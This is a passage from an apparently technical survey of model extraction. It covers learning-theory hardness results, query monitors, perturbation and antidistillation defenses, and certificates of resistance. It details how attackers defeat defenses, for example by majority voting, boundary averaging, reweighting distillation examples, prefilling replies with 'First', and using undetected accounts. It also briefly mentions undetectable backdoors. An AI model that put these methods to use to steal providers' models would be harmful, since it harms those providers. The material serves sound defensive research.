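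A second assumption, learning with errors, gives the same result for some fixed number of layers. It concerns linear equations with small errors in their right-hand sides, which seem infeasible to solve when the arithmetic wraps around, like hours on a clock. Rounding the scores barely protects a logistic regression, whose equations use ordinary arithmetic.

Learning from random examples becomes infeasible at much shallower depths. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues show this for networks with two hidden layers, under a related assumption called learning with rounding. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows it for one hidden layer, provided that the outputs contain a little random noise.

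| Hidden model | Random examples | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton (reads a string symbol by symbol with a limited memory) | Infeasible | Efficient |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | Infeasible if outputs are slightly noisy | Efficient if outputs are exact |
| ReLU network, two hidden layers | Infeasible | Efficient under extra conditions |
| ReLU network, six hidden layers | Infeasible | Infeasible |
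| Boolean formula | Infeasible | Infeasible |

Here, "infeasible" means that no efficient learner succeeds on the whole class, and every such result rests on a cryptographic assumption. For depths between one and six, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues link whether efficient learning is possible to the old open problem of how shallow a circuit can be and still compute pseudorandom functions.

### Running the provider's training again

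These results protect few models produced by ordinary training, because training is an efficient learning algorithm. The provider collected inputs, obtained labels and ran the algorithm in a feasible amount of time. An attacker with the same algorithm and similar inputs and computing power can repeat the process, using the provider's model to label the inputs. If the provider needed 50,000 labeled inputs, the attacker should need about 50,000 queries.

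The copy's fidelity follows from its accuracy, because if the original and the copy are each right on 95% of inputs, they disagree on at most 10%. The argument shows that an attacker can get a copy that is about as accurate as the original and usually agrees with it, but not that the attacker can recover the original's weights or reproduce its particular mistakes.

The argument also explains why ordinary training does not produce a network that computes a pseudorandom function. A training run that uses only inputs and labels is an efficient learner, so it would fail on such a function, and someone who knows the key has to build the network directly.

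Experiments by Shafran and colleagues come close to the situation the argument describes. Their attacker had a random subset of the provider's training inputs and queried the model for their labels.

| Task | Original's accuracy | Copy, 10% of inputs | Copy, 50% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 95.5% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 83.6% | 77.9% | 81.9% |

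The copies did almost as well when the attacker used the data set's correct labels instead of the model's answers. Full lists of probabilities didn't help much either, and didn't speed up training. The attacker therefore saved only the price of the labels, which Shafran and colleagues put at $2,000 to $2,400 for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The argument assumes that the training method works as well on the model's answers as on true labels, which it did in these tests. It also assumes that the attacker has the provider's resources, and this is the assumption that fails most often.

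An attacker may lack suitable inputs to query the model with. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has a one in ten million chance of being the kind of input a CIFAR-10 model was built for. An earlier attack that generates its own images needed 20 million queries. It would be cheaper than paying people for labels only if each query cost less than 0.012 cents, slightly more than the 0.01 cents Amazon used to charge. An attacker with 3,000 real images could pay up to 80 cents per query and still spend less than on human labels, though the copy would be clearly worse than the original. Medical records are harder to get than photos, so keeping the data secret protects a diagnostic model better than a photo classifier, unless an image generator can supply good substitutes.

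An attacker may also lack the computing power. A training run that costs $100 million can still be efficient in the theoretical sense. That price will deter most attackers, but the protection depends on their budgets and shrinks as computing gets cheaper. An attacker copying a language model can avoid most of the cost by starting from a pretrained model.

Finally, the provider may have put something into the model that training on ordinary examples would not produce. The MIT lectures describe backdoors, hidden triggers that let whoever planted them change a classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. Under cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant one that nobody can detect by querying the model. An attacker who reruns the training gets a classifier without the backdoor. The cryptography protects only the backdoor, so the part of the model that customers pay for is as easy to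 copy as before.

### A hard class with easy members

Like any lower bound for a class, the theorem does not establish how many ReLU networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn, or whether a provider's model is one of them. The class includes networks whose weights are all zero, and one query reveals what such a network does.

The result for pseudorandom functions is stronger because a learner fails on average over the keys, not just on one unlucky choice. A provider who drew a network at random from that family could rely on it, but training draws networks from a very different distribution, shaped by the data and by what the training algorithm can find. Ito and colleagues copied trained digit classifiers from labels alone, including some with six hidden layers. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the hardest networks and describes what happens as their size grows, but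 doesn't give the number of queries or hours needed for a network of a particular size.

To claim cryptographic protection, a provider would have to show that copying its own model would break the underlying hardness assumption. That requires a reduction for the models its training actually produces. The argument from rerunning the training suggests that such a reduction usually doesn't exist, at least against an attacker with resources similar to the provider's.

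### Limiting customers to ordinary queries

Many more classes are infeasible to learn from random examples than from chosen queries. A provider might therefore be able to prove security without the six layers if it could make every customer behave like a passive learner, because hardness results for random examples would then apply to attackers.

The noisy parity problem shows how much the provider could gain. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) defines it as recovering a secret string of bits from random examples. Each example consists of a random string and one bit, which gives the parity (odd or even) of the number of positions where the random string and the secret both have a 1. A fraction of these bits, less than half, are wrong. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can recover a long secret this way. An attacker who can choose queries can recover it easily,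 by sending strings that each contain a single 1. The correct answer to each query is one bit of the secret, and repeating the query averages out the errors. If 10% of the answers are wrong, independently each time, 21 repetitions for each of 1,000 bits recover the whole secret with a probability above 99.8%.

In 2023 Karchmer turned the idea into a formal framework for monitors, programs that check the distribution of a customer's queries and decide whether to keep answering. Roughly, a monitor is complete if it accepts queries that look like random draws from the honest distribution, which lets honest customers use the model freely. It is sound if it catches adversarial customers, so that anyone who gets past it can do no better at copying the model than someone who learns from such draws. If learning the provider's models from random examples is infeasible on average, then a sound monitor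 makes copying them infeasible too.

The proof is short because it takes the monitor as given, so the result depends on whether such a monitor exists. Karchmer proves that, if a strong form of the noisy parity assumption holds, no efficient monitor for models that small decision trees can compute is both sound and, in a basic sense, complete. Small trees are a natural test because they are among the classes where limiting customers to random examples should help most. They can be learned efficiently with chosen queries, but the lower bounds for broad families of algorithms that learn from random examples grow like $n^{\log n}$ for $n$ input bits, up to a constant in the exponent. With 1,000 bits and a constant of 1, that would be about $10^{30}$ steps.

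The result does not rule out defenses for other model classes, or defenses that use more than the pattern of queries. The signatures of Angluin and Kharitonov suggest one such defense, in which a provider answers only photos signed by a trusted camera. An attacker could then no longer send artificial pixels directly, but could still buy such a camera and photograph a printout, so the signature would limit the inputs less than it does in the theorem.

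Refusing inputs can also make a class harder to learn. Finite automata can be learned efficiently when the attacker may query any string, but Angluin and Kharitonov show that, under cryptographic assumptions, this is no longer true when queries are restricted to a suitable subset of strings. The subset has to be chosen carefully, and there is no evidence that restricting queries to natural-looking photos has a similar effect.

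Whether limiting customers' queries helps depends on what the attacker has to achieve. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) notes that membership queries often speed up learning, particularly when the learner has to succeed only on one known distribution of inputs. *On the Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* proves that if a learner must do well on every distribution, however badly the hidden model fits the assumed class, any class it can learn with membership queries can also be learned without them. A monitor can therefore help only against attackers who know which inputs they need accuracy on, and its designer must also know the distribution of honest queries.

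Because of that requirement, the provider's own training matters again. If honest queries look like the training inputs, the provider has already shown that an efficient algorithm can learn a good model from random examples of this kind. A perfect monitor would still answer those queries, and an attacker could train on the answers. The route needs a model that is hard to learn from customers' inputs, so the provider must have obtained it without training on such inputs. A laboratory might have trained it on experiments that it designed, or a bank might have written its lending rules by hand. Lending rules often take the form of a small decision tree, for which Karchmer's result rules out a complete and sound monitor.

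## Why altered answers must defeat every learner

A provider can answer every query but make some answers wrong, rather than refuse suspicious queries. A customer with a few questions may hardly notice, while an attacker who trains on thousands of answers could end up with a bad copy of the model. A perturbation defense is a rule for altering answers this way.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe such a rule $D$ by how often it returns a wrong label. If $f^*$ is the hidden model and $Y_x$ is the server's answer to the input $x$, the error rate on $x$ is

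$$\rho(x) = \Pr[Y_x \ne f^*(x)],$$

where the probability covers the server's own random choices. With two possible labels, an error rate of 1/2 makes the answer a fair coin flip that carries no information about $f^*(x)$. Honest customers pay for the defense too, since their share of wrong answers is the average of $\rho$ over the inputs they send.

### Voting the noise away

The simplest rule flips each label with the same probability, independently for each query. The attacker can undo it by sending each input many times and keeping the most common answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this works whenever the flip probability $\rho(x)$ is at most a constant $\rho < 1/2$ for every input, even if $\rho(x)$ varies between inputs.

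Take a learner that copies the model with $q$ truthful answers and fails with probability at most $\delta$. The attacker runs this learner but sends each of its inputs $r$ times and passes on the majority label. A majority is wrong only if at least half of the $r$ answers are wrong, although at most a fraction $\rho$ should be. By a standard inequality (a Chernoff bound), the probability of this is at most $e^{-r(1-2\rho)^2/8}$. With

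$$r = \frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta},$$

it is at most $\delta/q$. Adding up over the $q$ inputs, the probability that any majority is wrong is at most $\delta$. Otherwise the learner receives exactly the answers it would get from an honest server, so the whole attack succeeds with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

For the digit classifier with 64 inputs, the noise-free attack took 900 queries. If the server answers wrongly 40% of the time and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 1,960 repetitions of each query, or about 1.8 million queries in total. The inequality is loose, and a direct calculation shows that about 370 repetitions are enough.

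Chandrasekaran and colleagues did much better with dimension coupling, which splits the problem into many smaller ones and moves on without establishing each label with confidence. It reached a geometric error of 0.0001 with 36,546 queries. Little improvement on that is possible, because an answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits about the true label, which raises the counting bound from 842 queries to about 27,500.

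| Digit classifier, 40% wrong answers | Queries | Cost at Amazon's old price |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, as guaranteed by the proof | 1,764,000 | $176 |
| Majority vote, repetitions actually needed | about 333,000 | $33 |
| Dimension coupling, measured | 36,546 | $3.65 |
| Minimum for any learner with 95% success | about 27,500 | $2.75 |

The defense raised the cost of the attack from 9 cents to $3.65, but it ruined the service because honest customers got wrong answers 40% of the time. At a more tolerable error rate of 10%, the counting bound would less than double.

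With more than two labels, voting can work even when most answers are wrong. If a classifier with ten labels returns the right label 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong label appears less than 8% of the time, and the right one wins the vote.

### Noise that stays the same

Voting fails if the server gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same input. The server can do this without storing past answers, for example by using the input and a secret key to decide whether to flip the answer. Repeated answers are then no longer independent, so the proof no longer holds.

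This rarely helps much, because the attacker can usually find different inputs that reveal the same fact. A halfspace through the origin gives $x$, $2x$ and $3x$ the same label, so an attacker can take a majority vote over the answers to multiples of $x$. For the parity function of the last section, the attacker compares the answers to a random string and to the same string with one bit flipped. The true answers differ exactly when the secret has a 1 in that position.

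If 10% of answers are wrong, such a comparison gives the wrong result only when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. Voting over 51 random strings recovers all 1,000 bits with probability above 99.8%. This takes 51,051 queries, compared with 21,000 for fresh noise.

Fixed noise does protect a fact that shows up in the answer to only one input, such as the string that the password check accepts. It also leaves honest customers with errors that they can't remove by asking again.

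### A new classifier for every query

Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that a useful defense has to vary the error rate with the input and let it reach one half for some input. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed such a defense in 2014, a year before they published the ellipsoid method for copying halfspaces. Their server learns a bell-shaped distribution of linear classifiers, all of them accurate. For each query, it draws a new weight vector $w$ from this distribution and reports which side of that classifier's boundary the input falls on.

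The defense gives nearly all of its wrong answers near the boundary, where the drawn classifiers disagree. Suppose the input has length 1 and the weights are normally distributed around a central vector of length 1, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. At distance $m$ from the central boundary, the error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $m/\sigma$. The table uses $\sigma = 0.02$.

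| Distance from the boundary | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.125 (typical for a random input with 64 features) | about 2 in 10 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 16% |
| 0.002 | 46% |
| 0.0001 | 49.8% |

If inputs point in random directions, about 5% of all answers are wrong. Real data with a clear gap between the classes would produce fewer wrong answers. In the 2014 tests on 15 public data sets, the defense did not notably reduce accuracy, and it typically made the errors of active learners' copies about ten times as large.

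An active learner fails here because of the queries that usually make it efficient. Binary search queries inputs closer and closer to the boundary, since the remaining candidates disagree only there. The early answers are reliable, but once the search has narrowed the direction to within about 0.02, many answers are wrong, and a single wrong answer can make it discard the half that contains the hidden direction. Repeating each query and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because at a distance of 0.0001 from the boundary each label would take over a million repetitions.

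Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. For each input that dimension coupling generates, they drew 1,000 classifiers and found that, on average, about half gave the wrong answer. The ellipsoid method's inputs also lay very close to the boundary, and neither method could extract the model.

They then broke the defense with a much simpler learner, a passive one:

1. Draw $m$ random inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of length 1, evenly spread over all directions.
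2. Ask for the label $y_i$ of each, written as $+1$ or $-1$.
3. Add up $y_1x_1 + \dots + y_mx_m$, and use the direction of the sum as the copy's weight vector.

For example, suppose the hidden weight vector points straight up. The inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) then have the label $+1$, and (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) have the label $-1$. Multiplying each input by its label gives (0.6, 0.8) twice and (−0.6, 0.8) twice. The horizontal parts cancel, so the average is (0, 0.8). If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the expected average shrinks to (0, 0.64) but still points straight up.

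The same holds for inputs in every direction. Each input to the right of the hidden vector has a mirror image to the left that is equally likely and has the same error rate, so the sideways parts cancel on average. The upward part stays positive as long as the answers are right more often than wrong. Answers close to the boundary are almost random and add almost nothing to the sum on average, so the learner doesn't need to know which ones they are.

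The defense's errors fall near the boundary, where they harm this learner least, because an input there contributes little to the upward part even when its label is right. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and 64 features, 5% of the answers are wrong, but the sum is only about 1% shorter. Errors spread evenly over all inputs at the same rate would shorten it by 10%.

In the experiments, the averaging learner reached a geometric error of about 0.1 with at most 10,000 queries, which cost $1. If inputs are evenly spread, a copy with that error disagrees with the original on about 3% of them. An error of 0.001 took about 10 million queries, or $1,000. This learner needs many queries for high accuracy because its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. For 64 features, the error after $m$ queries should be about $\sqrt{99/m}$, so reaching 0.001 would take about 100 million queries.

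The proof requires that the classifiers scatter equally in all directions, but the actual defense can spread them unevenly. The proof's constants are also too conservative, requiring about 110 million queries for an error of 0.1 with 64 features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest cutting the constant by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in practice.

An attacker who understands the defense could do better still by measuring how uneven the coin flips are near the boundary. Starting with a rough copy, the attacker queries an input on the copy's boundary many times. If 52% of the answers are yes, the table's formula puts the hidden boundary 0.001 away, and the attacker can correct the copy by that amount. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and 64 features, repeating this in all 63 directions reaches an error of 0.001 after about 2.5 million queries, plus roughly 250,000 for the rough copy. The defense therefore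 defeated learners that treat each answer as a label to be trusted or outvoted, but queries near the boundary remained useful.

### Testing some learners and claiming all

To claim that a perturbation defense $D$ prevents copying is to say something about every learner in a large set. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of efficient learners and $\beta$ a small probability. The claim is

$$\text{for every } A \in \mathcal{E}: \quad \Pr[A \text{ reaches error} \le \varepsilon \text{ with } q \text{ queries}] \le \beta .$$

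The probability must also cover a random choice of the hidden model. Otherwise the claim is always false, because the set of learners includes a program that already contains the model.

A test shows the inequality only for the learners tried, $A_1, \dots, A_k$. A single successful extraction would refute the claim that it holds for every learner, but failed attempts can't prove that claim, however many there are. Even a large set of tested learners may not resemble the one an attacker uses, because the attacker can study the defense first and then pick or build a learner to beat it.

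The four inputs above show how a defense can be tailored to one learner. Suppose the server answers wrongly 40% of the time on (0.6, 0.8) and on its opposite, (−0.6, −0.8), and never on the other two. The sideways parts no longer cancel, and the average points 27° away from the hidden vector, however many queries the attacker makes. A provider who tested the defense only against averaging would think it excellent, but majority voting defeats it because the error rate never exceeds 40% on any input. The randomized classifier, by contrast, stops majority voting but fails against averaging.

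Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, consider a server that answers with fair coin flips in one region of the input space and truthfully elsewhere. They assume that the provider's model class contains a second model that gives the opposite label everywhere in that region and agrees with the hidden model elsewhere. Both models fit the answers equally well on average. They prove that a learner that picks the best-fitting model can't tell the two apart.

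Whether other learners could recover the hidden model depends on the class. Suppose the hidden model is a halfspace and the answers are random in a band of equal width on both sides of its boundary. No halfspace gives the opposite answers to the hidden one inside the band and the same answers outside it, so the theorem's assumption fails. An attacker can locate the two edges where the answers become random and draw the boundary halfway between them.

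If the server treats all customers alike, there is also a limit on what altering labels can achieve against any learner. Suppose honest customers get wrong answers at an average rate $u$, and let $g(x)$ be the server's more likely answer to $x$. Then $g$ and $f^*$ differ only where $\rho(x)$ is at least 1/2. At most a share $2u$ of honest customers' inputs can be like this, since otherwise the average error rate would exceed $u$. A copy of $g$ therefore agrees with the hidden model on at least $1-2u$ of those customers' inputs. If honest customers tolerate 1% wrong answers, a defense can make $g$ slow to learn, but an attacker who learns it will match the hidden model on at least 98% of the inputs honest customers send.

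### Defenses designed for a known learner

Defenders can do better when they know which learner the attacker will use. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) study this in a framework they call model privacy. They define the privacy level of a defense $M$ after $n$ queries as

$$\mathrm{PL}_n = \inf_{Q,\,T}\ \sup_{f^* \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f^*, \hat f_n)\big].$$

Here $Q$ is the attacker's way of choosing queries, $T$ is the learning method, and $\ell$ measures how far the copy $\hat f_n$ is from the hidden model. The infimum picks the attacker who does best on the hardest model in the class $\mathcal{F}$, so a defense with a high privacy level works against every attacker in the stated set. The result is stronger when that set is larger. Wang and colleagues compare defenses only at equal utility loss, which is the average error that honest customers see.

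In one of their cases, the attacker fits polynomials to numerical answers and uses a standard criterion to choose the degree. Without a defense, the attacker can recover the exact model with a few queries. Their defense, Order Disguise, waits for the whole batch of queries and then adds to the answers an error that depends on every query. Part of this error is a high-degree curve that no lower-degree polynomial can fit at the queried points, so the criterion selects too high a degree. Another part makes the resulting polynomial predict badly elsewhere.

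Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who sent between 20 and 500 queries to learn the hidden function $(2x-1)^2$. They compared no defense, independent noise, a constant added to every answer, correlated noise and Order Disguise. Only Order Disguise made the attacker's error larger than the error that honest customers saw. In theory, the ratio of the attacker's error to the customers' error can grow without limit as the number of queries increases.

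The result depends on how the attacker behaves. Order Disguise needs all the queries before it returns any answer, so a service that replies immediately can't use it in this form. It also targets an attacker who uses the data to choose the degree. Someone who suspects that the function is quadratic can restrict the fit to quadratics, and the theorem doesn't cover how well that works.

Wang and colleagues also prove results for unknown learners, where $T$ can be any method of computing a copy from the queries and answers. For smooth functions of one variable, if the noise is independent, the copy's squared error can fall like $n^{-2/3}$, so 10,000 times as many queries make it about 460 times smaller. If the noise is strongly correlated from one query to the next, averaging removes less of it, and part of the squared error falls only like $n^{-\gamma}$ for a small $\gamma$. With $\gamma =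 0.1$, 10,000 times as many queries make that part only 2.5 times smaller.

A shift shared by all the answers is most of what survives. An attacker who learns a few true values from another source could estimate the shift and subtract it. The theorem excludes such outside knowledge because its learners see only the queries and answers. It also assumes that the attacker sends randomly drawn inputs in one batch. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who sends queries one at a time may learn faster, and they leave open the question of how best to defend against such attackers.

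For linear classifiers that return only labels, flipping labels at random gives essentially no protection, in line with the voting argument. Moving the boundary by a constant amount protects better, because the attacker learns the moved boundary. The copy's error rate stays about equal to the rate of wrong answers honest customers get, which fits the limit derived above.

The framework's most practical test used a hate speech detector trained on nearly 160,000 sentences. At an assumed price of one cent per query, a copy made with 1,000 queries reached 90% of the original's performance for $10. Changing each answer independently hardly hindered the attacker. A defense called Misleading Shift worked much better. It pushes all answers toward the class that dominates the attacker's queries, which led the copies to put almost every sentence in one class.

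Misleading Shift adds the same constant to the log-odds of every answer, so it doesn't change which of two sentences gets the higher score. A copy trained on the shifted answers therefore still contains most of what an attacker needs. The attacker could label a few dozen sentences by hand, see that the copy's threshold is in the wrong place, and move it.

### Altered text

Researchers tested similar defenses for language models in 2026, mostly one called antidistillation sampling. As the provider's model (the teacher) writes an answer, this defense shifts the choice of each token toward tokens that should make a student model trained on the text perform worse. The original 2025 tests used a student that sent each question once and gave all the answers equal weight in training.

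In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) let the student give more weight to the examples that seem most useful for the task. They also tested their own defense, Product-of-Experts, which takes less computation and mixes the teacher's word probabilities with those of a small model. The table shows accuracy on school math problems.

| Defense | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, reweighted examples |
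|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |

Antidistillation sampling seemed to lower the student's score by 23 points, but reweighting recovered all but 5 of those points without extra queries. On harder competition problems, the ordinary student scored 9% under both defenses, and reweighting raised this to 13%, compared with 15% without a defense.

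Libon and colleagues instead deleted the repeated passages that often appear in a defended teacher's answers, which recovered much of the lost accuracy. When they also asked again after wrong answers, using twice as many queries in total, the student's accuracy returned almost to normal at the defense's three weakest settings. If the service also offered response prefill, starting every reply with "First" neutralized the defense at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate, given enough queries.

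In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) continued training the student after distillation, as a serious competitor would. Low and mild settings of antidistillation sampling hurt the student at first, but the gap to a student distilled from an undefended teacher almost disappeared after reinforcement learning, in which the student practices on problems with checkable answers. Only a setting that cut the teacher's performance by 86% did lasting damage to the student.

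A provider can also alter answers only for suspected attackers, which removes the limit that applies when all customers get the same treatment. The defense in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) changes the writing style of answers to flagged users, for example by adding digressions or dense jargon, and switches styles from one request to the next. It assumes a working detector. An attacker with one undetected account gets normal answers on that account and can compare them with the answers from other accounts.

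Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine simpler defenses, including paraphrasing, planted errors and shortened answers, against a student that uses no clever strategy. Across three benchmarks, the student's score fell substantially in only one of the 27 cases. These failures are conclusive, because a defense that fails against the simplest student also fails against any student that can imitate it. The one substantial drop came from removing the reasoning and returning only final answers, which cut the student's score on competition math from 67.8% to 31.4%. That defense also cut the score of the teacher's own answers from 78.4% to 12.6%, and it didn't lower the student's programming score.

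## What a certificate of resistance would have to say

A provider who wants to claim resistance needs a theorem that also covers learners nobody has tried. Such a theorem, or certificate, starts by stating three things: a set $\mathcal{A}$ of learners, including any data and models they already have, the distribution from which the hidden model $f^*$ comes, and the outputs the interface returns. It then limits what an attacker can achieve:

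$$\text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A} \text{ with at most } q \text{ queries:}\quad \Pr[\mathrm{Err}(\hat f) > \varepsilon] \ge 1-\delta .$$

It also limits the harm to honest customers, whose inputs follow some distribution $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{H}}[Y_x \ne f^*(x)] \le u ,$$

where $Y_x$ is the server's answer to $x$. In a PAC guarantee, $\delta$ was the chance that the learner fails. Here it is the chance that the attacker succeeds, so the provider wants it to be small.

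### A cap that certifies a small classifier

For a halfspace through the origin with 64 inputs, the counting bound gives a certificate of this form. Suppose that the server returns only true labels, that all directions of the weight vector are equally plausible to the attacker, and that inputs are evenly spread. Two such halfspaces disagree on 10% of inputs when their directions are 18° apart. Only about $2^{-111}$ of all directions lie within 18° of any given one, and $q$ yes-or-no answers can lead to at most $2^q$ different copies. Therefore

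$$\Pr[\text{copy disagrees on at most 10\% of inputs}] \le 2^{\,q-111} .$$

This is below 5% for $q = 106$. A provider who stops answering after 106 queries has a certificate with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $u = 0$. It covers every learner, including those that have unlimited computing time and construct their own inputs.

A higher query cap gives a weaker certificate. With a cap of 314 queries, the provider can be 95% sure only that the copy disagrees with the original on more than 1% of inputs. With a cap of 837, that figure falls to 0.003%, which is too small to matter to most thieves.

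The cap of 106 also applies to honest customers. A bank that used this classifier for loan applications could process 106 of them before the service closed for good. Resetting the count each month wouldn't work, because the attacker still has last month's answers.

A better proof might allow a somewhat higher cap, but not one above about 930. A customer who sends that many random, ordinary inputs can use the averaging learner from the last section to get, typically, within 18° of the hidden direction. A detector of strange queries would not flag this customer, so any cap that protects the model must also stop honest customers before they receive about 930 answers.

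### Changing one part at a time

Nine accounts with 106 answers each have 954 in total, more than the 900 the ellipsoid attack needed for a nearly exact copy. So $q$ has to count all the answers that could reach one attacker. Anthropic attributed more than 25,000 accounts to a single campaign. A provider who can't tell which accounts belong together has to apply the cap to all customers combined.

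If the provider adds a field with the exact weighted sum, an attacker can solve equations to recover the whole classifier from 64 answers, well under the cap. Because a 64-bit field allows up to $2^{64q}$ different sequences of answers, the certified cap from the counting bound falls from 106 queries to one. A certificate therefore has to list every field the interface returns, and it lapses when the provider adds another.

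The attacker's starting point matters as much. Suppose the attacker has trained a classifier on public data that agrees with the hidden one on 85% of inputs, so the hidden direction lies within 27° of a known one. If all directions in that range are equally plausible, the certified cap falls to 30 queries. An attacker whose public classifier agrees on 90% needs no queries. People who copy language models usually start with this kind of advantage, because they begin with a pretrained student.

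A certificate can also use the wrong error measure. The one above is based on disagreement with the hidden model. For the toy lender, the theft of Copy C would count as a failed attack under a certificate with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, although Copy C was the better product.

For honest customers, the cap has $u = 0$ because every answer the server gives is correct. But $u$ doesn't count the customers the server turns away, so a certificate should also state how many queries the cap allows. If the provider alters answers instead of refusing queries, $u$ limits what it can certify. Because of the $1-2u$ limit from the last section, a defense that treats all customers alike and gives 1% wrong answers can't certify 10% disagreement on honest inputs against learners with unlimited queries and computing time.

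A provider can get a stronger result by shrinking $\mathcal{A}$. For example, it can exclude learners with unlimited computing time, but the certificate then depends on a cryptographic assumption. Karchmer's monitors, if they existed for the model in question, would restrict $\mathcal{A}$ to customers whose queries look like random draws.

### Four theorems and what they certify

Several papers present theorems as support for a defense. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on the number of honest answers a server should give. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) bounds how well an attacker can restore altered scores. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on how well its defense generalizes. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proves that one form of extraction is computationally hard.

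| Theorem | Kind of bound | Learners covered | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bound, used as a query cap | Lower bound on queries | Every learner with the stated prior knowledge | The copy disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of inputs |
| Chen and colleagues, QUEEN | Upper bound on the error of a measurement | One fixed copy | A given number of examples is enough to measure that copy's error |
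| Tang and colleagues, ModelGuard | Lower bound on the error of restored scores | Every method of restoring them | Nobody can recover the exact scores |
| Cheng and colleagues, MISLEADER | Upper bounds on gaps between two averages | Copies from a set class, under conditions on the queries or on smoothness | The provider's measurements are close to the true values |
| Ajarra and Basu | Neither; it concerns computing time | Anyone who must find a small query set that identifies every candidate | Finding that set is hard in the worst case |

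**QUEEN** protects image classifiers that return a probability for every class. The design assumes that inputs near the center of a class, as the classifier's internal features place them, teach a copy the most. The server marks a small circle around each query it answers in this central region. Once the circles cover a set share of the region, it returns false probabilities there, calculated to push a copy's training in the wrong direction. To choose the share, Chen and colleagues cap the number of honest answers at

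$$\hat\eta = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} ,$$

which they read as the most answers an attacker can have without getting the error below $\varepsilon$. For 10% error and $\delta = 0.05$, the cap is 184.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is about testing a copy rather than training one. If you test one fixed copy on $\eta$ random inputs, the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\eta\varepsilon^2}$. So 184 examples are enough to measure a copy's error to within 10 percentage points, but this doesn't mean a learner needs that many to do well. For the rule on a line, three answers locate the threshold to within 0.0625, which beats the 10% target. The formula also doesn't depend on the model, so it gives 184 for both a threshold and a network with millions of weights.

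**ModelGuard** comes with a real lower bound. Its stronger version replaces each list of probabilities with a stored list that has the same top class and lies within a set distance, so many different true lists produce the same answer. Let $Y$ be the true probabilities for $N$ queries and $C$ classes, $\hat Y$ the altered ones, and $r$ any method of restoring them. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(\hat Y) - Y\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid\hat Y)\right) .$$

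The conditional entropy $h(Y\mid\hat Y)$ measures how spread out the possible true values remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. The attacker's best guess is the average of all true values that fit the altered value, so its expected squared error is their variance. The bound follows because, for a given entropy, a bell curve has the smallest variance. If an attacker knows only that a score lies in an interval of width 0.1, the bound gives a typical error of at least 0.024, and the actual figure is 0.029.

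The formula should leave one class out of each list. The probabilities in a list add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and including it makes the entropy minus infinity and the bound zero. The entropy must also account for everything else the attacker knows, such as the inputs and the answers to similar inputs. Tang and colleagues don't calculate this entropy for a real attacker, and use the number of stored lists as a stand-in.

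Under these conditions, the bound covers every recovery method, however much computing it uses. But it applies to the scores, and the defense deliberately leaves the top label unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and train on labels. The next table shows the accuracy of copies made with 50,000 queries. Each paper used separately trained original models, so the columns without a defense differ.

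| Defense and task | No defense | Attacker trusts the scores | Attacker uses labels only | Best attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN, small photos (CIFAR-10) | 87.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| QUEEN, 200 bird species | 80.8% | 0.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| ModelGuard, small photos (CIFAR-10) | 87.3% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| ModelGuard, 200 bird species | 71.3% | 53.0% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

QUEEN reduces a naive attacker to guessing. Against the best attack on CIFAR-10, it lowered the copy's accuracy by about 3 points and the protected model's by 2.7. Both defenses do better on the bird dataset, where a single label reveals less about how the model ranks the 200 species. Tang and colleagues conclude that no defense that preserves the top label can be effective on CIFAR-10.

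**MISLEADER** replaces the original model with one trained to agree with it on ordinary inputs while making a simulated copy trained on its answers do badly. The final service averages three such networks of different designs. The first theorem bounds the gap between the value of this combined objective on $n$ training inputs and its true value. One part of the bound depends on how flexible the networks are, and the other shrinks as $n$ grows. For 50,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the second part is about 0.5% of the largest possible loss.

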